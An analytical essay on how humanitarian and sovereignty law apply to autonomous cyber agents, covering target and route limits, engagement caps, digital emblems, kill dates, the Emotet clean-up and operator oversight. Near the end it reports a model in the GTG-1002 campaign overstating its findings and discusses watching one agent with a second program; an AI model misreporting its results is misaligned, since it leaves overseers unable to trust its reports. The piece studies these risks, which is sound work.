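Even a tool that damages only its target may pass through countries that have nothing to do with the conflict. Target matching controls where the payload runs but not where the tool travels, so it does not keep the software out of those countries' computers the way an area limit normally keeps a drone out of their airspace.

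States disagree about whether entering a computer abroad is unlawful in itself, as Schmitt (2020) describes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that international law contains no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in a state's affairs. France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland hold that such a rule exists. NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations also recognizes the rule, with a British reservation.

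Schmitt considers the majority position more defensible. He and Liis Vihul have argued elsewhere that an intrusion violates sovereignty only if the interference reaches a certain threshold or affects functions that belong to government. On the British view, Stuxnet's dormant copies around the world violated nobody's sovereignty. On the majority view, the answer would depend on where the threshold lies, and a copy that only takes up disk space is probably below it.

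Schmitt argues that when a military unit uses an autonomous capability, the operation is legally the state's own, whether or not the unit anticipated the consequences. A government therefore could not disclaim an intrusion into a Swiss company because the software had chosen the route. It would still have to answer the separate question of whether the intrusion broke a rule.

In an armed conflict, the law of neutrality also applies. The Hague Convention V of 1907 forbids the warring parties to move troops or convoys of munitions across neutral territory, but it does not require a neutral state to stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables. A cyber tool can reasonably be compared to a telegram while it crosses a cable as data, but it looks more like a weapon on neutral ground when it stops on a neutral company's server, runs there and uses that server to attack the next machine.

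Commanders can reduce this risk by restricting the route as well as the target, for example by letting the tool travel only through machines they have rented or machines in enemy territory. To enforce such a rule, the tool has to determine which country it is in, using the same geolocation data that can fail to distinguish a bank's head office from its branches. Cloud companies may also move a customer's work to another country without telling anyone outside, so a route that an operator checked in the morning may cross a neutral state by evening.

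## Limits on kinds of target and number of engagements

A tool that keeps to its permitted route can still attack the wrong kind of machine, or too many of them. To prevent similar errors with physical autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, using them only where there are no civilians, and capping the number of strikes.

### Military by nature and military by use

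Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel by use while soldiers are staying there. The hill, the bridge and the hotel lose that status when circumstances change, and a target description can hardly specify what the enemy intends to do with a bridge. If there is doubt about the status of an object that normally serves civilians, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

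Some computers are military by nature, such as one that guides a missile or turns radar echoes into tracks. Most systems that armed forces rely on are not, because they use the same commercial software, rented cloud storage and civilian carriers as everyone else. A rented server is a military objective only while the army uses it, and its use can change faster than a hotel's. The cloud company may move the army's ordering system to another computer overnight and use the first one to store a school's timetable.

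If states applied the ICRC's limit to software, an autonomous agent would have few targets left. An army could fairly object that it would be allowed to bomb a rented server but not to send an agent to switch it off, which would do less damage. However, the limit concerns only weapons that choose their own targets. An agent could search for missile-guidance computers by itself, but a person would have to name any machine that is military only by use and check that it was still a military target on the day of the attack. The army could no longer attack shared systems it had not yet found, which are also the ones it knows least about.

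### An air-defence controller and a cloud region

A computer that directs the missiles of one air-defence battery is military by nature. If it runs software that nobody else uses, on a network that connects only the battery's radar, launchers and command vehicle, and no civilian service depends on it, an agent confined to that network could stop it with little risk to civilians. The choice of payload still matters. Shutting the computer down would prevent the battery from firing, but corrupting the radar picture might lead the crew to mistake an airliner for a bomber.

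The enemy's defence ministry rents 400 virtual servers in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a company runs as one unit. Sixty clinics keep their patient records in the same region. Nothing in the region is military by nature, but the ministry plans operations on its servers, so those servers may be a military objective by use.

How much cyber infrastructure counts as the target depends on how finely the attacker divides it. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* quotes Costa Rica's position that the attacker must assess cyber infrastructure part by part, at the lowest level practically possible. It also records that France would decide case by case after a detailed analysis and wants commanders to watch the effects of the whole operation because systems are so closely connected.

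The attacker has at least three options:

- cut the region's power, which stops the clinics along with the ministry;
- disable the login service that all customers share, with much the same result;
- break into the ministry's own account and stop its 400 servers, which leaves the clinics running.

Only the third option fits Costa Rica's approach. It may also be the least effective, because the ministry could restart from backups in another region within hours. A commander may then be tempted to attack the shared login service. An agent told to "keep the ministry offline" might choose the same target, so its instructions would have to expressly exclude shared services.

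### What the absence of civilians could mean in a network

In a network, the absence of civilians could mean that the software cannot reach any civilian machine, or that no civilian service depends on the target. The air-defence network meets both conditions. The cloud region fails the first, and the attacker would need to know a lot about the ministry's servers to be sure of the second.

Both conditions are necessary. Limiting what the software can reach protects civilians if it spreads beyond its target. Even software that works as intended can harm civilians who depend on the target, so operators also need to check for those dependencies.

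An attacker cannot set up barriers inside someone else's cloud, and warning the clinics would probably alert the ministry too. Only the defending side can separate them, and Article 58 of the Protocol requires it to keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as feasible. If a ministry shares a cloud with clinics anyway, the attacker must still count the harm to the clinics.

### Whether data is an object

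An agent might also damage only data. The Protocol protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found that only 11 states had addressed the question. Seven held that data is an object, two that it is not, and two wanted further study.

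Israel and Denmark take the narrow view, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* also lists Chile. Scholars who share this view include Ori Pomson and Michael Schmitt, who edited the first *Tallinn Manual*. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "object" is something visible and tangible. Some add that the drafters understood the word this way and that its meaning has not changed since.

France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica take the wider view, as do the scholars Heather Harrison Dinniss and Kubo Mačák. The ICRC regards the question as unresolved but warns that excluding essential civilian data, such as tax records, bank accounts and election lists, would leave a serious gap in protection. Although the narrow view fits the word "object" better, the wider view better serves a treaty meant to protect civilians. Seven states have taken one side and two or three the other, but this does not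 settle the question because most states have said nothing about it.

Even states that take the narrow view accept that deleting data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things, for example by removing the doses from a hospital's prescriptions. The two sides disagree about deletions that cause hardship without injury, though these may still count as attacks if they stop a system from working. Of the 24 states whose positions mention attacks, Biggio and Kastelic class 12 as taking a broad view of the term and six as requiring something like physical harm.

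Suppose a ministry's cloud account holds both war plans and retired clerks' pension records, and a commander tells an agent to delete the files. On the narrow view of both "object" and "attack", the commander owes the pensioners little more than constant care, so the agent could delete all the files without anyone weighing the pensioners' loss against the military advantage.

On the wider view, the war plans are a military objective and the pension records are civilian, so the agent has to tell them apart. Biggio and Kastelic would treat a program that erases data uncontrollably across a data centre as indiscriminate. Even an agent that sorts files with 99.9 per cent accuracy would misclassify about 1,000 in a million.

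The wider view also helps the attacker, because it makes the war plans themselves a lawful target. Under the narrow view, only the computers and the building that holds them could be lawful targets. If deleting the plans would bring a similar advantage to destroying the data centre, the commander may have to choose deletion as the less dangerous option. French and Danish forces that shared an agent would have to follow the stricter rule or give the agent different instructions for each country's operations.

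Medical and humanitarian data is protected whether or not data legally counts as an object. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that warring parties must "respect and protect" medical services, which also rules out interfering with their work. Deleting or encrypting patient records breaks that rule.

### Counting engagements

A limit on the number of engagements has to define what counts as one engagement. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific object, even if the weapon strikes it several times at once. This is easy to apply to a drone that destroys one radar after another, but the engagements of software that copies itself could be counted in several ways.

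In this example, a commander sends a tool against an air-defence network with 12 sites. The tool infects 300 computers and releases its payload on 36 of them, three at each site. The table shows the effect of a cap of ten engagements per order.

| What counts as one engagement | Total | Where the cap stops the tool | Orders needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each computer infected | 300 | After ten computers, perhaps before it reaches any site | 30 |
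| Each payload released | 36 | At the fourth site, after hitting one of its three computers | 4 |
| Each site attacked | 12 | After ten sites | 2 |
| The whole campaign | 1 | It does not stop the tool | 1 |

If the whole campaign counts as one engagement, a cap of ten would allow ten such campaigns, with 3,000 infections and 360 payloads. That would defeat the purpose of a cap. States that insist on assessing the military advantage of an attack as a whole could still count engagements in smaller units.

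Counting each infection as an engagement is too strict for a tool that has to spread between computers, because a dormant copy counts the same as a wrecked controller. Stuxnet would have reached a limit of ten infections almost immediately, although it is known to have damaged machinery at only one plant. But only a count of infections shows how many bystanders' computers the tool has entered, so a separate, higher limit on infections would make sense.

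Payloads are the closest equivalent of strikes. A government might prefer to count sites, since three computers at one site do a single job. Costa Rica's part-by-part approach, however, suggests that each computer should count separately if the attacker has to assess each one separately to decide whether it is a lawful target.

Even a strict cap on the number of payloads limits harm only if there is also a limit on what each payload may hit. The Convention on Cluster Munitions can rely on a numerical limit because each submunition it permits engages a single object, but one cyber payload may disable anything from a single radar screen to the login service of an entire cloud region.

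The cap is also hard to enforce when the tool spreads by itself. If every copy, including each new one, may infect three computers, ten rounds of copying produce 88,572 infections. A similar limit on Stuxnet's spread by USB stick did not contain it, though it also had other ways to spread.

The copies can keep to a total limit by sharing one count, but this requires a connection that an isolated network may not have. Alternatively, each copy can divide its remaining allowance among the copies it makes, so that a limit of ten still applies to all of them together. This works without a connection, but part of the allowance goes unused whenever a copy ends up somewhere with no targets.

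### The ICRC's digital emblem

An agent can spare medical systems only if it recognises them. A pilot may see a red cross on a hospital roof, but the hospital's server has no established equivalent. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographically signed statement that a system has special protection under humanitarian law. The emblem would not change the law or block an intruder.

Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, set out the requirements in a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. An agent could check for an emblem in four steps:

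1. It finds the domain name of the machine it is about to affect.
2. It looks up whether that name has an emblem, for instance in the internet's directory of domain names.
3. It checks the signature, which shows that the emblem is genuine and belongs to this machine.
4. It checks that a state or another competent authority has authorised whoever issued the emblem.

If the emblem is valid, the agent leaves the machine alone. This check suits software well because the agent does not have to guess from file names whether a server belongs to a hospital. The agent should check every machine it passes through, since the duty to respect medical services also covers machines on the way to the target.

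Not every machine has a domain name, though, and a missing emblem does not show that a machine is a lawful target, because the law also protects unmarked hospitals. Fainchtein and colleagues reserve these emblems for services used only for protected purposes. In the cloud region, the clinics could mark their own record systems, but the company could not mark the login service it also provides to the ministry. An agent would find no emblem on the login service, and disabling it would cut off the clinics.

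### Standards and trials

Standardisation of digital emblems began late, partly because people disagreed about who should be allowed to use them, Ermert reported in *DIEM* from an IETF meeting in Dublin. The working group started in July 2025. According to the IETF's announcement, it must first complete the requirements, then a general design, and then the method for finding and checking emblems. The group planned to issue a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025 but published another draft of them in July 2026.

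On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. But Swissinfo's *Nouvelle étape au CICR vers un emblème humanitaire numérique* reports that the prototype still needs testing, standardisation and validation, and that nobody has settled who would certify humanitarian organisations. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* lists its specification only as a related document, which the working group has not adopted.

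The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, opened two studies in December 2025. ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* gives January 2028 as the date for one of them. The ICRC wants states to write the digital emblem into humanitarian law once the technical standards are ready, so armed forces are unlikely to have a legal duty to check for it before then.

### Objections to the emblem

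An emblem shows attackers where the hospitals are, which may help criminals who extort money from them. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that marking a system can increase the risk of a targeted attack. They propose letting each operator weigh the risk and remove the emblem without leaving any sign that it was there, though removal does not help against someone who has already recorded it. A large hospital reveals little by using an emblem, because its website already identifies it as a hospital, but a small aid group with a list of refugees may be safer without one.

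An army could also abuse the emblem by marking its own command server. The signature makes the emblem hard to forge, but it shows only who vouched for the server, which in a war may be the enemy government. The ICRC nevertheless rejects central approval because it wants the authority responsible for each user to be able to decide quickly when and where to display the emblem. The physical emblem works the same way, so attackers may have the same doubts about a marked server as about a marked ambulance.

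Attackers would not look for emblems if doing so gave them away, so the draft requires a check that the target cannot detect. This makes violations harder to prove, because a victim can show only that the emblem was available at the time of the attack. Only the attacker's own records, if the attacker kept any, would show whether the agent read it. In Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, Philippe Stoll, who works on the project for the ICRC, says that attackers will no longer be able to claim they didn't know, but a victim could not disprove that claim without those records.

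## Time limits, kill dates and self-deletion

A server that had no emblem when an agent checked it in March may have one by June. Anything else a commander checks before activation may also change. Boulanin and colleagues call the gap between a weapon's activation and its use of force "temporal distancing", and it could last hours, weeks or even months. A time limit stops the weapon while the commander's assumptions are still likely to hold.

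How short the limit should be depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day of a change that matters, such as a new civilian user on a military server, and that one day's chance does not depend on another's. The probability that a survey of the server is still correct after t days is then

P(still correct) = 0.99^t

This gives 74 per cent after 30 days and 39 per cent after 94 days, the time between the March survey and the June activation in the fuel-logistics server example. A commander who wants to be at least 95 per cent sure has to act within five days or survey again. If the daily chance is only 0.1 per cent, that limit rises to 51 days.

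Nobody will know the daily chance exactly, and changes tend to come in bursts, for example when a company moves all its systems to a new supplier in one weekend. Still, the calculation suggests that the limit should run from the last survey, not from activation. If operators survey a network in March and activate a tool in June, the tool relies on information that is about three months old, even if its limit is one hour.

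The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS asks states to ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" lets a state rely on a built-in mechanism alone.

### Three durations

A time limit on a cyber operation can refer to three different periods:

- how long the software acts, by spreading or running its payload;
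- how long it stays in the system, whether or not it is doing anything;
- how long its effects last.

Suppose operators place an implant on an army's railway-dispatch server on 1 February. On 20 August, 200 days later, the payload runs for 40 seconds and scrambles the timetable. Trains run late for nine days, and some passengers miss hospital appointments. The attacking army could truthfully call this a 40-second operation, but that description omits how long the implant was on the server and how long the disruption lasted.

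Unlike a bomb, which is destroyed when it explodes, software can remain in place after it finishes its work. It can also disappear within a minute and leave damage that takes weeks to repair. NotPetya disrupted an American health system's administration for almost a month, far longer than the program needed to encrypt the data.

A kill date limits how long the software operates, and self-deletion limits how long it stays on a machine. Neither determines how long the effects last, which depends on what the payload does. A flood of traffic ends when the sending machines stop, but a wiped disk remains wiped after the software is gone. Developers can write a payload that blocks a server for six hours and then unblocks it, although the people who work with the server may need days to clear the backlog. Proportionality depends mainly on how long the effects last, so a commander needs to know more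 than the kill date to judge it.

### How the mechanisms work

A kill date, such as the one in Stuxnet, is a date written into a program's code. The program checks the computer's clock and, if the date has passed, stops spreading, withholds its payload or shuts down.

A run-time limit counts from activation, so it suits an operation whose starting date nobody can fix in advance. Each copy of the tool has to inherit the time its parent has left. Otherwise, a tool with a 24-hour limit could copy itself after 23 hours, each new copy could do the same with a fresh count, and the tool would never expire.

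Self-deletion removes the program's files and the settings that start it. It can follow a date, a completed task or a command. It reaches only what the developers listed for removal on that one machine, so a good deal can survive:

- **Opened access.** Stolen passwords still work, and so do any hidden accounts the tool created. Another intruder can use them.
- **Altered settings.** If the tool switched off a security check or changed a controller's limits, the machine keeps running that way until someone notices.
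- **Copies in backups.** An administrator who restores last month's backup may restore the tool with it. A kill date still works in the restored copy, provided the clock is right.
- **Copies held by analysts.** Security companies collect malicious programs and exchange them. After police shut down the criminal program Emotet in 2021, the few samples that the German company G DATA still saw came from such exchanges, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Emotet takedown has an impact* (2021).

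### The Emotet clean-up of 25 April 2021

Emotet is the best-documented large case of software removing itself on a set date, which police chose. It first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Its operators later installed other criminals' software, including ransomware, on the computers it had infected. On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken control of its infrastructure (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021).

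According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police outside the United States replaced Emotet on servers in their jurisdiction with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as one of Emotet's routine updates. The file cut the computers off from the criminals, and Germany's federal police, the BKA, had them contact a police server instead.

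The file also contained a removal routine, set to run at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The BKA said it waited almost three months because it needed to identify the affected systems, so that it could secure evidence and let the owners clean their computers thoroughly. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, similarly suggested that administrators needed time to examine their machines and check for other infections.

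Duo's *Law enforcement update kills Emotet on infected devices* reports that researchers saw the routine start on schedule. The routine deleted the service and the start-up setting that had kept Emotet running. It then tried to move the program's file to a temporary folder, failed, and shut the program down. The file therefore seems to have stayed on the disk with nothing to start it.

WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice from an American security network for water utilities, points out that the removal of Emotet left other files and any additional malware in place. AusCERT, an Australian response team, had already warned that everything the botnet had installed over the years was still a threat. An owner who heard that the police had cleaned the computer might have stopped looking for ransomware that was still on it.

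It is also unclear how many computers the routine cleaned. Only those that fetched the police file had a removal date. The American authorities counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. WaterISAC wrote of roughly one million remaining infections, but SecurityWeek gives that figure for the network before the takeover. The BKA said it had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its servers. These numbers measure different things, and many owners had probably cleaned or replaced their machines in the meantime.

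The police had advantages that a military operator would rarely have. They controlled the servers, the program already accepted updates, and the routine only had to remove something. Even so, the routine removed particular copies of Emotet without ending Emotet itself. A month after the takeover, Trend Micro, another security company, warned that nobody knew what resources the gang still had. New copies of Emotet were spreading again by November 2021.

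### How time limits fail

A kill date is only as reliable as the clock it depends on. When the small battery that keeps a computer's clock running dies, the clock may jump back by years, and clocks on isolated networks can drift for a long time before anyone corrects them. A fast clock harms only the operation, by ending the attack early, but a slow one lets the attack continue after the commander's information is out of date. Developers can reduce this danger by having the program compare several sources of time and stop if they disagree.

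People also change clocks on purpose. An analyst may set a clock back to study a program that would otherwise shut down, and a defender who knows the kill date can set it forward to make the program expire. That gives attackers a reason to hide the date or leave it out.

The first report on the Emotet file wrongly gave the removal date as 25 March instead of 25 April, because the code numbered months from zero, which made April month 3. The police had set the date correctly, but a programmer who made the same mistake when setting a kill date would give the tool an extra month.

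A program that acts only at an exact moment will miss it if the machine is switched off at the time. The police file avoided this problem by calling the removal routine at once if the deadline had already passed, according to a copy of the Malwarebytes analysis on Makologics. A program with a kill date likewise has to check the date every time it starts, before doing anything else.

Someone who captures a tool may be able to remove its kill date or replace it with a later one, in which case the original users' limit would not apply to the new version.

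Even without such technical failures, a limit can take effect too late because somebody chose its date for convenience. If the agent next to the fuel-logistics server had carried a kill date of 31 December, when its legal authorisation ran out, it would still have stopped the server on 12 June and cut off the hospital's diesel. A kill date of 9 April, 30 days after the survey, would have prevented that. To attack in June, the operators would have had to look at the server again and renew the agent, and they might have discovered the hospital's orders.

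Each new survey needed to renew an agent's expiry date risks exposing the agent, and an agent that expires just before a battle is useless to its commander. An armed force will therefore tend to choose late expiry dates. It could instead set a late date for removing the implant and a short time limit for the payload, which would run only if operators had confirmed within, say, the past five days who was using the target.

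### Mines that must disarm themselves

States have already written rules for weapons that outlast their purpose. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates land mines, distinguishes three ways a mine can become harmless. Self-destruction destroys the mine, self-neutralization makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation occurs when an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted.

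Software has rough equivalents for all three. Deletion corresponds to destruction, and a kill date that leaves a dead file behind corresponds to neutralization. The Emotet "uninstall" was closer to neutralization. The battery is the hardest to imitate because code does not run down. The closest substitute is a permission that expires, such as a digital key that operators must renew. The tool then stops when renewals stop, even if its own clock is wrong, but this works only where renewals can reach it.

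The Protocol's Technical Annex sets reliability rates for anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft, and for hand-laid ones outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With back-up self-deactivation, no more than 1 in 1,000 of all the mines may still work after 120 days. If the full 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the back-up may therefore fail in only 1 per cent of those.

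The Protocol sets no fixed time limit for other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. As far as feasible, they must stop working when they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were placed. Negotiators later tried to agree on stricter rules for these mines, and a coordinator's paper in UNODA's library lists "active life" among the most controversial issues.

A state could test a kill date far more cheaply than a mine. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 copy in 1,000 fails to stop, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which they can run on simulated machines in an afternoon. But the result would be a weaker guide to performance in the field than it is for mines. Mines fail individually, through a damp fuse or a weak battery, so testers can use a sample to estimate how many of the rest will fail. Software mostly fails for reasons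 that all copies share. A mistake in handling dates may never appear on the test machines but affect every computer with a certain operating system, and a back-up that depends on the same clock would not help.

Another difficulty is that the makers of a tool that spreads by itself may never learn how many copies exist, as the conflicting figures for Emotet suggest, whereas an army knows how many mines it has laid. If there are 100,000 copies, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 leaves 100 working. Unlike a leftover mine, which can explode only once, each of those copies can produce thousands more.

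A rate would therefore make sense for a fixed version of a tool that does not spread, used on a stated list of systems. For a tool that does spread, a rule would first have to require the copying to stop well before the payload expires. The mechanism that stops the copying should not share a clock or code with the one that disables the payload.

Other parts of the Protocol transfer more easily. Hand-laid mines need no self-destruct mechanism if soldiers fence and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. An armed force could likewise omit the kill date from a tool on a network it watches continuously, as long as it removes the tool before losing access. The Protocol also bans certain anti-tampering devices that can keep working after the mine no longer works. A comparable rule would forbid leaving a hidden account in place after the payload that needed it has expired.

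The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which came a year after these rules, is a reason to be cautious about relying on expiry. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week and having severe consequences for years after soldiers lay them. The states behind the ban did not consider a tested self-destruct mechanism enough for a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a child. Most cyber tools are less dangerous, but one that attacks hospital equipment as readily as radar has a similar fault.

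### Self-deletion and evidence

A tool that deletes itself can do no more harm on that machine, and nobody can find it there later and reuse it. But deletion also destroys evidence of what the tool did. The victim needs that evidence most urgently, to find out which settings the tool changed and whether the data is still correct. Investigators need it to establish who attacked and whether the attack was lawful. Criminals and spies use self-deletion to destroy this evidence, so a victim cannot tell whether a state deleted its tool out of caution or to hide what it did.

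The conflict is less severe if stopping and erasing are separate steps. The police separated them when they made Emotet harmless in January but did not remove it until April. A military tool could likewise have one date after which its payload cannot run and a later date for deletion. But a dormant tool remains available to anyone who finds it, and the longer it stays in place, the more likely the enemy is to learn how it works, so commanders will usually prefer to erase it at once.

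Records kept outside the tool would preserve some evidence after it deletes itself. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons requires states to have effective internal means of investigating incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, but it does not specify what records they must keep. The mine protocol requires each side to record where its mines are and keep the records. When active hostilities end, each side must use them to protect civilians and give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the details of mines in areas it no longer controls. It may delay sharing those details while either side's troops are still on the other's territory.

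For a cyber tool, a comparable record would begin before activation, when the armed force would store an exact copy of the version being used, the order, the date of the last survey and the reason for the expiry date. During the operation, the tool would report each machine it entered and each setting it changed to a server that the operating unit cannot edit. Each log entry would include a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that later alterations could be detected. After the war, the state would give the victims a list of the machines and changes, as it would hand over a map of a minefield.

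This works badly in isolated networks, where the need is greatest, because a tool there cannot send reports out. It could leave an encrypted log for inspectors to open later, but any file that remains after the tool deletes itself can reveal the operation. The attacker writes the record, and a tool that misinterprets its environment will log its mistakes as facts. Storing the records in one place also creates a target, because a thief would get the tool, a list of the networks it entered and perhaps the passwords.

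States may also refuse to disclose anything, since many never admit to their cyber operations even in peacetime. Under the minefield rule, states are somewhat less reluctant to disclose because each side wants the other's maps. A state that expects to find foreign implants in its own power grid after a war has a similar reason to agree to disclosure.

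## What operators must understand and who is accountable

While a tool runs, its operators may be able to see only the log it keeps for investigators. How much the operators learn from that log depends on what they already know about the tool, the network it has entered and the people who rely on that network. Article 36 wants users to have accurate information of this kind, but in a cyber operation it is usually split among several people, none of whom has all of it.

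### Three kinds of understanding

Suppose a commander wants an autonomous agent to enter the network of an enemy naval port, find the server that assigns berths and disable it for two days. To judge the attack, the commander has to understand the agent, the network and whatever depends on the network.

| What the commander must understand | Evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool: what it treats as a target, how it fails, which commands it accepts | Code, test results, records of earlier errors | Developers and testers |
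| The target network: its machines, connections and defences at the time | Reconnaissance, network diagrams, accounts from people who have worked there | Intelligence analysts |
| What depends on the network: the services and people that need it | Contracts, customer lists, timetables, knowledge of how the port works | The owner and its customers; analysts can reconstruct part of it |

The legal adviser knows which facts matter to the law but has to get them from the others. In the port example, the developers know that the agent recognises the server by its scheduling software. The analysts know that two servers, both owned by the port authority, run this software. None of them knows that one of the servers also schedules the ferry that takes dialysis patients to the mainland. The agent may therefore strand the patients even though everyone has given the commander correct information.

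A good adviser would therefore ask whether the reconnaissance would have revealed a civilian ferry if there were one. A week of monitoring would probably miss a timetable that the ferry company sends only once a month.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* interprets the duty of constant care as requiring situational awareness throughout an operation. Lawyers who apply this to autonomous cyber capabilities conclude that commanders may have to map the enemy's network before an attack, and civilian networks too if the attack could affect them. Commanders should also use information from outside cyberspace and have experts available to interpret the results.

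A standard of constant awareness, read literally, is impossible to meet once software is inside a network from which it cannot report. The standard is more workable if it means that commanders must find out beforehand what they will be unable to observe and set the tool's limits accordingly.

Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, asks for something similar in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN talks. The statement calls an adequate understanding of a system's effects in their context a key component of meaningful human control. It also warns that even realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, rule-following systems will behave.

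### Mapping a network usually means entering it

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that states must map their adversaries' networks in advance where feasible, even though this usually requires breaking into them. In his view, an autonomous agent without a map can neither aim accurately nor avoid excessive harm, and there may be no time to make one after the adversary has struck. He would even require a state to send someone abroad with a thumb drive if no other method would work. The *Tallinn Manual* experts did not settle whether this violates sovereignty, but Margulies considers it lawful because better knowledge of other states' systems leads to more accurate responses.

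In his example, the imaginary state of Arcadia hides software in the government networks of its rival, Pacifica. The software studies the networks and can strike back if Pacifica attacks. If Pacifica finds and removes it, Arcadia would have to plant a newer version, where feasible.

The program Arcadia calls a precaution is also a weapon, already in place in peacetime. Pacifica has no reason to believe that Arcadia's intentions are good, so it has a strong reason to plant a similar program of its own. A duty meant to spare civilians would then leave both countries with hostile software in their networks, ready to act. A surveying tool that cannot carry a payload would be less dangerous, though Pacifica might not be able to tell it from a weapon.

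Breaking into civilian networks to protect civilians is even harder to justify, because a scan can crash old hospital equipment and a criminal may later use whatever access the analysts opened. Analysts can learn a good deal without breaking in, from sources such as suppliers' customer lists, public tenders and news reports about past failures. In the port, the ferry company's website might be enough.

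Margulies is more persuasive about the opposite case, where a state cannot carry out reconnaissance and so cannot be reasonably certain that its agent will be precise enough. If the state uses the agent anyway, Margulies argues, that is a reason to infer that it has broken the rule of proportionality. This argument does not depend on a duty to spy.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

Developers cannot always tell the commander how their own tool reaches its results. Margulies compares two kinds of machine learning: decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branches that a reviewer can follow, and neural networks, which pass data through many layers and weigh more variables than a person can picture. These layers generally make neural networks more accurate, but they also make the results hard to explain.

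A model can also fit its data well and still make wrong predictions. Margulies describes one that ranked pneumonia patients by how urgently they needed treatment. It rated those with asthma as low risk because such patients had done well in the past, but they had done well because doctors knew they were in danger and sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the error only when they compared the model's results with the data behind them.

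A cyber agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose operators have always taken special care with servers connected to hospitals, so attacks on those servers have rarely hurt anyone. An agent trained on the records of these attacks may treat a connection to a hospital as a sign that a server is safe to attack.

Testers can investigate such a model by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the result changes. If an agent stops classing a server as military when testers change only the server's name, it was relying heavily on the name. But the result can also depend on combinations of features. Forty features that can each be present or absent form 780 pairs and about a trillion possible combinations (2^40), and testers can try only a small fraction of those combinations.

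Designers can also build a decision tree that approximates the network's results and study the tree instead. Reviewers can follow the tree, but its results may differ from the network's in the unusual cases they most need to understand.

Margulies wants people outside the chain of command, including civilian engineers, to review how agents have performed in the field. He thinks reviewers should consider whether the technology was suitable at all, and designers should have to act on their findings. He argues from law and offers no trials, so it remains unclear how many errors such reviews would catch. Because the reviews would follow deployment, they also could not prevent the harm caused by the first mistake.

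### Relying on the agent's own reports

Operators who cannot explain an agent's choices can still check what it has done if they have a source of information other than the agent, but often they don't. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators learned about the victims' networks largely from a model that overstated its findings. If the agent in the port mistakes the ferry company's server for a navy server, it will report that it has stopped a navy server.

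A second program with different training could watch the first and raise an alarm when they disagree. Margulies calls this coordination, and considers it necessary partly because an adversary may try to deceive the agent. In another of his examples, Pacifica alters unused parts of its code so that a government network looks civilian to Arcadia's software. Such a trick is less likely to fool two differently trained programs than one. He draws a comparison with the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners, whose software pushed the nose down because it relied on a single faulty sensor.

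A second program adds little if it learned from the same examples as the first or read the same false label on a server. A source outside the network is more independent. For example, if satellite images show warships still coming and going as usual, an analyst has reason to doubt the agent's report of success.

A complete report can be as unhelpful as a missing one if it is too long to read. An agent that enters 300 machines and records 500 events on each produces 150,000 lines, which would take a person almost 42 hours to read at one line per second. Another program can summarise them, but then the operators depend on that program to recognise what matters. *Human vs Machine*, a Cipher Brief article about Ukraine, describes a similar problem in physical combat, where human control can exist only in name when there are more targets than any operator can review.

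### Deference to machine output

Operators may also trust an agent too much to check it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is a familiar problem with physical weapons. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how this bias depends on what people know about AI. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

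If the same is true of military staff, a short introductory course could make commanders more trusting without making them better judges. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because its participants were members of the public and the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI instead of training some of them. The participants also did not have to supervise an agent for hours, as an operator in a cyber operation might.

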